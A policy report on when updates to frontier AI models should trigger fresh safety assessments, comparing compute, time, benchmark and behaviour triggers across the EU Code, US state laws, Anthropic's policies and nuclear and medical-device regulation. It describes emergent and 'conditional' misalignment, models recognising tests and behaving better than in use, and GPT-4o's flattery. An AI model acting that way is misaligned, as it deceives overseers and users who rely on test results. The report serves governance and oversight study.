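These findings may not generalise far. Domingues and colleagues used datasets meant to make models misbehave, trained each combination only once and relied on AI judges. When they trained models on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, the shift was close to zero. The two newest models were also the least affected, though the fine-tuning method may not have reached enough of Qwen3.8-27B to change it.

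*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment but found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples appeared to correct a model almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in answer length. This makes emergent misalignment look less like a general danger of fine-tuning, but it doesn't help anyone set a threshold. If the outcome depends on details such as answer length, a developer can't infer it from the size of the run.

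### How the run compares with the EU's one-third criterion

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model has 671 billion parameters. If each of the 5,400 examples was 1,000 tokens long, which is a generous assumption, the run took about

6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (5.4 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations.

The true figure is probably lower, because this model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

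| Quantity | Operations | Compared with the insecure-code run |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure-code run on a 671-billion-parameter model (estimate) | 2 × 10^19 | – |
| One-third criterion, lowest figure for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 5 orders of magnitude larger |
| One-third criterion for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 | About 7 orders of magnitude larger |

A company could repeat the run every day for 400 years before reaching the lower of the two thresholds. The triggers that developers used in 2023 and 2024 would not have caught the run either, because it adds about 0.0002 percent to the compute of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

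### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safeguards

Most updates don't involve harmful data, but several research groups have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmful responses rose by an average of 6.51 percent in models of a common design, and their own experiments showed some weakening after training on secure code. Domingues and colleagues found almost no weakening in their harmless comparison runs, but they were testing for the narrower problem of bad behaviour spreading to other subjects.

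The average effect therefore seems small, but a particular behaviour can still change a lot. In a sample change report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), a model recommended urgent medical care in 10.8 percent of test cases after a fine-tune, down from 29.0 percent. The sample report lists this as evidence about a possible substantial modification under the EU AI Act, but notes that Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold, so the figure doesn't settle the legal question.

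### More ability from the same weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published work on ways to improve a model after its main training run, such as tools, better prompts and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps). For each method, it estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

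If those estimates were right, a single cheap improvement could exceed Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, provided the company counted it as effective compute. But the estimates came from a review of 2023 methods rather than new experiments, and the gains varied by task.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much someone could improve an open model's hacking ability with eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, without outside help or a stronger model. The chip time costs less than $36. The model's success rate on 36 puzzles from a high-school competition rose from 58 percent to above 81 percent. At full speed, the chip would perform about 3 × 10^19 operations in that time, about 100,000 times fewer than the lowest one-third figure. The most effective method left the weights unchanged, so it would add nothing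 to a count of training compute. However, the puzzles were easy, and the result does not show that $36 would buy a similar gain on a real network.

The UK's AI Security Institute has the broadest recent data on extra computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models released between April 2025 and April 2026 far more tokens per attempt than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table compares results at each test's usual budget and at the larger one, averaged over six models.

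| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
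| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budget less than doubled. HealthBench is better evidence that a larger budget doesn't help on some tasks, since its budget grew 625-fold. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models.

For severe risks, the hacking results matter most. The institute tested ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, and all were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Their scores are therefore lower bounds, and a developer could release a model that hacks better by raising the computation per answer, without changing the weights. McFadyen and colleagues told the models in these tests whether they had succeeded. This is fairly realistic because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an attacker usually knows whether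 an attack worked.

Scaffolding may also add capabilities that a model of the same size can't learn through training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained to imitate a scaffolded system did not match it at equal size. Larger models, or models allowed to reason for longer, could narrow or close the gap. Testing the weights alone could therefore understate what a customer can do with good scaffolding.

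Some evidence points the other way. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis, that scaffolding is losing its advantage because developers now train models to plan, run code and recover from errors themselves. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a study of AI agents that train other models, extra tokens improved results on easier benchmarks, but about 14 million more tokens led to only one more solved problem on the hardest, which is within the normal variation between runs. More computation helps most when the model already has a workable approach and needs more attempts to carry it out.

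### Where compute and test scores are good guides

Compute remains a sensible guide for large changes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an experiment that retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The experiment found that such innovations made training about 6,930 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023, the product of a factor of about 2,700 that depended on scale and a factor of about 2.6 that did not. If this is right, many innovations help mainly when developers also train with much more compute, so a training run with ten times the compute is still a strong reason to expect a more capable model.

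A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, though. The same source cites an estimate, from 231 language models, that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months over 2012–2023. If that rate continued, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would perform as well as one trained with about ten times as much compute in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 75. A threshold set in effective compute would correct for this to the extent that the developer estimates effective compute accurately.

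Developers can also reduce the compute they count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that raise a model's capabilities while saving training compute, which could keep it below a legal threshold. The EU has some protection because its 10^25 figure is only one of several ways to identify a model with systemic risk, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains.

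Betley's eight questions could show a developer roughly how much a fine-tune had affected a model's behaviour, but not what had changed. Domingues and colleagues compared them with their own much longer test across all 104 fine-tuned models, and the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). But models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions on average, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the longer test. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

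Benchmarks can also work as a trigger, as OpenAI's hacking tests did for GPT-5.3-Codex. Only two of the three tests showed a gain, so running just one could have missed it.

Model size may help developers decide where to look for emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and emergent misalignment, which appeared consistently only in models above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a jump at 200 billion. They also found strong effects in small models with other datasets. It would be reasonable to check large models more often, but not to exempt small ones.

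### The cost of testing everything

Under the token limits in the UK institute's experiments, running one model through all seven benchmarks would take 4,340 attempts and at most about 73 billion tokens. This would cost up to about $73,000 at an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, so a large developer could afford thorough automated testing of an update every week.

It could not so easily repeat the work for every version of the product. Testing one update across the 36 combinations of prompts, tools and computation from the example at the start would cost about $2.6 million, and testing weekly updates for a year would cost more than $130 million. The actual cost of these tests would be lower because many attempts would stop early, but the estimates exclude the slower tests that need people.

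A less demanding approach is to measure behaviour directly but briefly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They expected direct testing to be "moderately burdensome", and concluded that compute, cost and the amount of training data could replace it only after experiments show that these figures predict changes in behaviour.

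They preferred to score a model in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences between the old and new versions. Suppose one model improves by half a point in all four areas, while another improves by two points in one area and not at all in the others. Both have a total difference of 2. That may be fine for a regulator asking whether this is a new model, but for someone worried about severe risk, the second model is the one to test, and taking the largest single difference would identify it (2 against 0.5). They acknowledged that their preferred measure would miss gains on a few specific tasks, and left changes in a model's tendencies for later work.

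*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) raises another objection, that efforts to measure change began without a settled definition of "model." Pacchiardi and colleagues treat tools and scaffolding as separate from the model, whereas the EU Code counts a model with new tools as a different version. The same hacking gain could therefore count as a change in the model under the EU Code but not under the other definition.

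### What the tests themselves can miss

A benchmark stops working as a trigger when models come close to a perfect score. If a model already solves 95 percent of a set of problems, the next version can gain at most five percentage points, however much better it is. Testers build harder tests in response, but they can then compare the new version with the last one only by running both on the new test.

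A low token limit causes a similar problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. Tests with a small fixed budget may therefore understate the newest models most, and two versions with similar scores may differ much more when given larger budgets. The number of problems also matters. In a set of 12, solving one more raises the score by 8.3 points, which is more than many real improvements would.

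Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related problem, though it studied remedies for misalignment, not test recognition. It examined three common remedies: mixing harmless data into the training, fine-tuning the model afterwards on good behaviour, and using special prompts during training to keep the bad behaviour from spreading. Each could produce a model that passed standard tests but was as broadly misaligned as before when a certain, hard-to-predict cue appeared in the conversation.

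This is a serious problem for a developer that repairs a faulty update and then tests the repair. A clean result would be good evidence about situations that resemble the test, but much weaker evidence about a customer's software, which has its own instructions and documents. Varying the test conditions and monitoring the model after release would help.

### What each kind of trigger tends to catch

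| Trigger | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Long training runs, including months of reinforcement learning | Short fine-tunes, new tools, more computation per answer, looser filters |
| Elapsed time | Gradual change, and updates that nobody thought important | Sudden changes between two dates |
| Benchmark score | Gains in the abilities tested, if the test is hard enough and allows enough tokens | Changes in conduct, gains that need tools absent from the test, and any gain near the top of the scale |
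| Measured behaviour | Weaker refusals, deception and other faults covered by the test | New abilities, faults that nobody thought to test, and behaviour that depends on an unusual cue |

The value of a time trigger depends on the tests that follow it. A developer that ran the same saturated benchmark every six months would keep getting the same uninformative result. A time trigger is still the best protection against a fault that nobody suspects, like GPT-4o's flattery, provided that someone later adds a test for it.

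Compute and behaviour triggers work well together. A developer could use compute to decide when a model needs slow tests by experts, and run a few hundred automated questions to check its behaviour whenever the weights change. Adding a tool or letting the model reason for longer would trigger neither. To catch those changes, the developer needs a rule that names them, or a benchmark that it reruns with the new tools and the full reasoning allowance.

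## What would each rule require for the same six updates?

Larkfield is an invented company with annual revenue of $2 billion. It trains a model on 5 × 10^26 FLOP, completes a full safety assessment and releases the model in California, New York and the EU in early January 2027, just after New York's law takes effect. The model is Larkfield's most capable, and the company has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice. Larkfield then considers six updates, each on its own:

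1. It rewrites the system prompt.
2. It adds web browsing and code execution.
3. It runs reinforcement learning with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which slightly raises the model's hacking scores.
4. It distils a smaller model, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
5. It loosens safeguards for vetted customers.
6. It ships ten monthly updates, each multiplying effective compute by 1.15.

Larkfield also needs a safety framework of its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all stopped using a compute multiple, so the compute-based rule in this comparison comes from an older policy, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025 and was replaced in February 2026. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The judgement-based rule comes from version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, in which Anthropic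 asks whether a model is "significantly more capable" than any it has publicly analysed.

The deadline and the decision-maker mostly depend on the rule, not on the update:

| Rule | What may be due | By when | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | New tests | After fourfold growth or six months of improvements | The developer, from its own estimate |
| Anthropic 3.4 | A public risk analysis | At release; for looser safeguards, usually the next Risk Report | The developer's Responsible Scaling Officer |
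| California and New York | A public transparency report | At release or before | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues |
| EU Code | A full assessment, then a filing with the AI Office | Assessment before release; filing within five business days of the developer approving the report | The developer, then the Commission if it investigates |

A few duties apply whichever update Larkfield makes. Both states require regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, though Larkfield has nothing to summarise if it made no assessment. It must also keep its EU technical documentation current and provide it on request. None of the updates affects its New York registration. According to IRMI, developers renew that registration every two years, or when the model's owner or the registered details change.

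### The results

The quoted words in the table are the ones that make an answer uncertain.

| Update | Anthropic 2.2 | Anthropic 3.4 | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System prompt | No tests | No analysis | Probably no report ("version") | Probably no new assessment ("materially") |
| 2. New tools | No tests | Unclear ("significantly more capable") | Unclear ("substantially modified") | Almost certainly an assessment and a filing ("materially") |
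| 3. Reinforcement learning | Almost certainly no tests | Probably no analysis ("significantly") | Probably no report ("substantially") | Probably quick tests at most ("materially") |
| 4. Distilled model | No tests | No separate analysis | Probably no report ("other material modifications") | Probably an assessment and a filing ("large pre-training run") |
| 5. Looser safeguards | No tests | A later Risk Report ("noteworthy") | Unclear ("version") | Probably an assessment and a filing ("materially undermined") |
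| 6. Ten small updates | Tests by July | Risk Report by July; a separate analysis is unclear ("significantly") | Unclear ("existing frontier model") | A new assessment and a filing by July, perhaps sooner |

### The system prompt

The Code (Samwald and colleagues) comes closest to imposing a duty here. It requires the Model Report to include the system prompt, so the AI Office's copy is out of date as soon as Larkfield changes the prompt. But Larkfield has to update the report only if the change materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Otherwise it can send the new prompt with its next six-month update.

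The answer would be different for a prompt that told the model to finish hacking tasks without asking for confirmation. Such a prompt could materially change the model's "propensities", the Code's word for its tendencies, so Larkfield would have to complete a full assessment first.

A prompt that made the model much more cautious would also change its propensities. Read literally, the Code's examples would require Larkfield to assess that repair in full before releasing it, which would leave customers with the faulty version for longer. This is a good reason to read the examples as illustrations of the general rule. A repair that only lowers the risk does not undermine the case for accepting the risk.

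### Web browsing and code execution

The rules differ most on new tools. Adding them in version 2.2 uses no training compute, so a compute threshold would not require testing unless Larkfield converts the gain in ability into an equivalent amount of compute, as Davidson and colleagues did for similar improvements.

The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a material change. If Larkfield approves its updated report and releases the tools on Monday 1 March, it must have finished the assessment by then and give the AI Office the report by 8 March.

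The assessment may take less work if Larkfield can reuse its January test results. In January, it had to test the model with the tools it was planning or considering, and with tools it knew were in use with similar models unless it could rule out similar use of its own model. Many chatbots already browse the web and run code, so Larkfield should have tested both. If it didn't, the AI Office would have grounds to object to the January assessment as well as the update.

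The answer is unclear in California and New York. Larkfield could argue that a browser is "other software" and that the model is the same as before. The Attorney General could reply that the January report listed the model's intended uses, and a program that runs code on a customer's computer adds new ones.

New York gives Larkfield slightly less room to avoid the question. AGORA's copy of the California law requires a large developer to have a framework that "describes how" it approaches each topic, including how it decides that a model is substantially modified. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles the same topics. A framework that didn't mention tools might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

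Under version 3.4, the answer depends on the analysis Larkfield published in January. If that analysis covered the model with a browser and code execution, the updated product is no more capable than the one Larkfield analysed. If it covered the model only as a chatbot, the update might count as "significantly more capable", but only if Larkfield's officer thinks the comparison should include tools.

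### A small gain in hacking ability

The reinforcement-learning run uses twice the compute at which the EU presumes an entire model poses systemic risk, but only 4 percent of the compute Larkfield used to train the original model. The updated model's effective compute would reach four times the January level only if the new training method were about 3.85 times as efficient as the old one (1.04 × 3.85 ≈ 4).

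Larkfield knows that the gain is slight only because it ran the tests. Neither state law requires it to run them, and version 3.4 includes no promise to test every update. Under the Code, whether Larkfield must test depends on the trigger points it chose. A trigger at the end of each post-training phase would require testing after this run, but a trigger at every doubling of compute would not. METR's framework template includes both triggers.

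Whether a slight gain matters also depends on where the model started. Suppose Larkfield's next risk tier in cybersecurity begins at a score of 60 percent. A rise from 40 to 43 percent probably changes nothing before the six-month update. A rise from 58 to 61 percent would almost certainly require a new assessment, because it moves the model into a tier for which Larkfield may need stronger safeguards. In the two states, entering the tier would lead to a new report only if Larkfield, or later a court, treated the update as a substantial modification.

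### The distilled model

The distilled model could fall outside the two state laws. Its own training used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold for a frontier model. If only that compute counts, Larkfield doesn't have to produce a transparency report for the model or cover it in its framework.

The count would be 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 11 times as high, if distillation is one of the "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Larkfield has the better argument, because distillation does not change the preceding model. New York's decision to drop its rule on distilled models probably supports Larkfield's argument too.

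The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the small model exceeds it even without counting its parent's compute. It is unclear whether the small model counts as a new model, which the European Commission says depends on whether there was a new "large pre-training run".

If Larkfield trains the small model from scratch, partly on the large model's answers, that phrase seems to fit. Larkfield must complete a full assessment before release and give the AI Office a Model Report by the release date. If it instead starts from a trimmed copy of the large model, the result is probably another version of the January model, and Larkfield must update that model's report only if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold.

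Counting the small model as a new model would add less work than Larkfield might expect. Larkfield can cover both models in one Model Report if the assessment of one can't be understood without the other. The small model may also qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than the large one, in which case Larkfield needs no outside evaluators and no public summary.

If Larkfield had used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would matter much more whether the small model counts as a new model or as a version of the January model. The Commission tells providers that they need not count the compute that trained the parent model, but must count the compute the parent used to generate private training data. A new model would therefore fall below the 10^25 threshold and probably outside the Code's safety chapter, while a version of the January model would stay inside it.

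### Looser safeguards for vetted customers

When Larkfield loosens a filter, it has no change in model capability to measure under a capability rule. Under version 3.4, the company would report the looser filter only if it thought the change "noteworthy".

The Code's five examples of reasons to update a Model Report don't include weaker safeguards. The Code does include safeguards becoming "materially less effective" in its examples of reasons to review the whole framework. The general rule on Model Reports still applies, though, so Larkfield must reassess before release if its January case relied on the filter for every customer.

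Larkfield could reply that vetting is a safeguard, since the Code recommends limiting access to vetted users. This argument would be strongest if Larkfield had planned and assessed the vetted programme in January, and weaker if its vetting required only a form and a credit card.

In the two states, even a new report might reveal little. It would have to state any "generally applicable" restrictions on use, which an exception for vetted customers leaves unchanged. Larkfield would also have to summarise its risk assessments, but those could date from January.

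The ban on misleading statements might have more effect. If Larkfield's January report says that a filter blocks dangerous hacking requests from all customers, that claim becomes false when Larkfield releases the looser version. Leaving an old page online may or may not count as making a statement, but a careful lawyer would correct the page. The public would then learn of the change even if no one had decided that the model was substantially modified.

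### Ten monthly updates

Larkfield ships one update a month from February to November. Ten increases of 15 percent multiply to 1.15^10 ≈ 4.05.

| Update | Month | Effective compute compared with January | Compared with the previous version | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | 1.15 | 1.15 | – |
| 3 | April | 1.52 | 1.15 | – |
| 5 | June | 2.01 | 1.15 | Twofold |
| 6 | July | 2.31 | 1.15 | Six months |
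| 8 | September | 3.06 | 1.15 | – |
| 10 | November | 4.05 | 1.15 | Fourfold |

The model passes a fourfold threshold with the last update if the baseline is the January assessment. If each update is compared only with the previous version, the model never passes that threshold, however many updates follow. A sixfold threshold, like Google DeepMind's old one, would take 13 updates to reach even from the January baseline.

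The fourfold result is also sensitive to small changes in the estimated monthly gain. If Larkfield estimated the gain at 14 percent instead of 15, the total would be 3.71 and no test would be due. The break-even figure is 14.87 percent, and estimates of training efficiency cannot be expected to be that precise.

Version 2.2 had the right baseline, because Anthropic measured both limits from the last comprehensive assessment. But Larkfield would reach the time limit first. Six months of improvements would have accumulated by July, so it would run a comprehensive assessment and both counts would restart. By November the model would have grown by a factor of only 1.75 since July (1.15^4), so the fourfold limit would never apply.

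That assumes someone checks the date. One objection in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion of an earlier version of the policy on the forum LessWrong, was that Anthropic would only "routinely" check whether either limit had passed. The critic wanted Anthropic to commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

The other rules use different baselines:

| Rule | What Larkfield compares the new version with | Can small changes go unnoticed? |
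|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4 | The most capable model it has publicly analysed | Not for long, because a Risk Report is due at least every six months |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | The last version that had a full assessment | Less easily, but "material" is a judgement |
| California and New York | An "existing frontier model", undefined | Yes, if this means the previous version |
| EU Code, general rule | The justification in the last Model Report | Only within the safety margin |
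| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" | A reference model that has been through the full process | Yes, if Larkfield changes the reference each month |

Under version 3.4, if Larkfield published a system card with each update, it might never have a "significantly more capable" model, but the public would have ten analyses to compare. If it published no cards, the January baseline would remain in place until the next Risk Report, and the growing gap in capability might require a separate analysis before then.

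The state laws offer the least protection against this series. If the "existing frontier model" is last month's version, the developer could need ten reports or none, depending on whether a 15 percent gain counts as substantial. If it is the January version, the developer should need a report at some point, but the laws don't specify when.

The Code should trigger an assessment by July at the latest, when Larkfield's six-month update falls due. By then the model has 2.31 times the effective compute of the January version. If Larkfield's safety margin were only a doubling of effective compute, the fifth update would use it up, and Larkfield would have to finish a full assessment before releasing that update in June.

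Larkfield can't easily avoid this by calling each version "similarly safe" to the one before, because a version must go through the full process before it can serve as the baseline. If Larkfield skips that process for its monthly updates, the January version remains the baseline. If it completes the process each month, the baseline can drift, but the AI Office will have ten reports from which it could detect the drift.

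A second exception could be more useful to Larkfield. A signatory may skip the six-month update if it will "place a more capable model on the market in less than a month", and a company on a monthly schedule could claim this exception every time a report came due. The better reading is that the exception does not cover updates. Under the AI Act, a provider places a model on the market only once, when it first supplies it in the EU, and the Commission regards each of Larkfield's later versions as the same model. But the Code also defines "model" as a single version when a signatory compares models, so Larkfield could argue that the exception covers its updates.

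The EU's rule for companies that modify another developer's model has the same problem. Suppose another company licensed the weights and made the ten updates, and all the growth came from extra training compute. Each update would use 15 percent of the compute behind the version before it, well below the one-third criterion. Their combined compute would pass a third of the original compute with the third update, in April. The Commission refers to the compute used for "the modification" and does not say whether a modifier has to add several together.

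## Who should decide what counts as a material change?

For most of Larkfield's six updates, the result depended on how the company read a word such as "materially" or "substantially". There are three main ways to settle what those words mean: the developer could decide and publish its criterion, the legislature could fix a number, or a regulator or outside auditor could set or approve the criterion. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, put parts of all three into his bills in 2024 and 2025. US regulators have tried versions of them for nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft long enough to show how each can fail.

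### The developer decides and publishes its criterion

The argument for letting developers decide is that they know their models best. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the group's view that "frontier AI labs possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks".

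The working group concluded from this that companies should disclose more, not that they should judge alone. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to show that "safety does not stifle success". The bill requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but it also lets them set their own standards.

The July 2025 version of the clause on modified models would have required a large developer to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". The enacted clause mentions only the report, so it does not require developers to explain which changes lead to new tests.

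The working group also gave the best reply, recalling that tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The company that knows a product best may also gain the most from calling a change minor. Publishing the criterion for a material change helps only if it is precise enough for outsiders to show that the company has broken it, and most of the published frameworks give no criterion.

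Supporters could answer that the law should require a more precise criterion but still let the developer write it. The committee proposed something close to this, with amendments that would have made developers state capability thresholds in their protocols and disclose when a model exceeded one.

### The legislature fixes a number

The strongest argument for a numerical threshold is that outsiders can check it. The working group compared thresholds by how early a company can tell whether it meets them, how easily it can measure them, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The July version of SB 53 directed the Attorney General to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the large developer". Developers can determine training compute fairly early and easily because they plan it before a run starts, but outsiders have a harder time verifying it because the developer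 keeps the logs.

Lawmakers have mostly used such numbers to decide who is regulated, as with SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold and the European Commission's one-third criterion. Using one to decide when developers must report on updates to their own models would be new, but the same argument would support it.

In his veto message, Newsom mainly replied that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that regulation must "keep pace with the technology itself". The working group agreed with researchers who had written that "a single threshold metric is inadequate for governance". The objection is even stronger for updates, because short training runs and new tools can change a model's risks with almost no training compute.

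The working group wanted lawmakers to keep numerical thresholds but create a way to update them and, if necessary, replace the metric altogether. Someone has to make those updates, which leads to the third answer. The July version of SB 53 gave the job to the Attorney General, but only the Legislature could extend the law to poorer or less advanced developers, even if the Attorney General found that they also created catastrophic risk. The final version removed the Attorney General's power to make updates.

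### A regulator or auditor sets the criterion

SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside a state agency. The board would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, adopted regulations updating which models the law covered, and set standards for auditors. It could probably have written guidance on modified models too.

In 2025 the Assembly committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that outside auditors check each year whether developers had followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The auditors would have checked whether a developer had applied its criterion for a modified model, but not whether the criterion was a good one.

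Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it even before the committee added audits, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless amended.

One serious objection to giving a regulator the decision is that it may know less than the company and take longer, which would delay useful updates. Another is that it may write its rule on too little evidence. The committee's analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warns that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but the same passage warns that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, so it doesn't settle the matter. The older regimes provide some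 evidence on both objections.

### Nuclear plants: the operator judges, and inspectors check

The US federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets the operator of a nuclear plant make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. The operator must first get a licence amendment from the NRC if the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. Several of these concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. Others cover a new type of accident or a switch to a different method of calculating safety.

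The operator's staff first check whether the rule applies. They then screen the change to see whether it could harm a function that the plant's design depends on, and they record their reasons even if the answer is no. If the change could cause such harm, they evaluate it in writing against the eight criteria. The operator keeps the records and sends the NRC a summary of its evaluations at least every 24 months.

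The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments"* (2016) reports about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, of which about five lead to a full evaluation. Each site applies for about one licence amendment every ten years because of the eight criteria alone. For a site with one reactor, that works out to about one application for every 4,750 screenings.

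The low number could mean that operators rarely make risky changes, or that they rarely admit to making them. Inspectors check a sample of changes, and the best-known failure happened at a plant where their sample had included the change involved.

#### San Onofre

Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. It decided that the replacement needed no licence amendment apart from some changes to the technical specifications. This was normal practice. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59 since 1989, and only six had obtained an amendment first.

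In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked. The radiation dose to the public was tiny, but the company found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other. It closed the plant for good in June 2013.

NRC inspectors had reviewed the company's evaluation in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine inspection, and found nothing wrong. Specialists who read the same file after the shutdown found that some conclusions lacked enough support and that the company had not listed some changes of method. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspection had reached the right answer. Officials still disagreed about whether the company had needed an amendment.

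The NRC's staff defended the rule. In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) found that the leak came from a design error nobody had recognised, so the company could not have considered it in its evaluation. The rule assumes that engineers have already checked the design by other means. The staff proposed better training and guidance but no change to the rule.

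This defence is only partly convincing. It explains why the company's evaluation missed the error, but an amendment would have brought in a second group of experts. A former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that the design was fundamentally flawed and that the NRC would not have approved it. He was speaking in hindsight, though, and other officials thought the company had not needed an amendment.

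AI developers face the same difficulty. OpenAI judged its 2025 update to GPT-4o to be minor based on tests that did not measure flattery. Recording that judgement in a written evaluation would not have corrected it.

#### Who reads the records

The NRC also did less checking than its rules suggest. The Inspector General looked at the NRC's reviews of 21 updated safety reports in 2014 and found that staff had finished only five within the 90 days allowed. Nine took more than a year. In its 2016 audit, the office reported that the NRC-endorsed industry guidance on the rule did not clearly define "more than a minimal increase". An inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. The NRC was also about to stop reviewing the 24-month summaries and rely on inspections instead.

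### Medical devices: the manufacturer makes the first decision

Most US medical devices that need clearance get it through a 510(k) premarket notification, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer must submit a new notification before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in its intended use. It may not sell the changed device until the FDA has cleared it.

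A medical device manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change requires a new submission. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to make it, with flowcharts for changes to labels, technology and materials, and 18 pages of examples. If the manufacturer decides against a new submission, it must still document the change, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the records.

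The FDA's guidance is the best evidence on how well this system has worked, though it is not an audit and doesn't show how often manufacturers wrongly decided not to submit. The FDA acknowledges in the guidance that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret the words "major" and "significant" differently. Congress created the system in 1976, and the FDA issued its first guidance on the question in 1997. The words remained open to dispute for decades, even with a regulator trying to explain them.

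AI regulators should probably not copy the device rule's treatment of safety improvements. A manufacturer that changes a device to make it significantly safer will usually need a new submission, because the regulation covers significant effects in either direction. If the same rule applied to chatbots, OpenAI might have had to wait for clearance before it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The nuclear criteria on accidents and malfunctions, by contrast, apply only when a change makes something worse or adds a new danger.

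The FDA has another way to deal with frequent updates, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its planned changes and how it will make them, and the agency reviews and authorises them in advance. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) builds on an earlier proposal for device software that uses AI. The EU's exception for systems that continue to learn is similar, but a provider can often assess its own plan.

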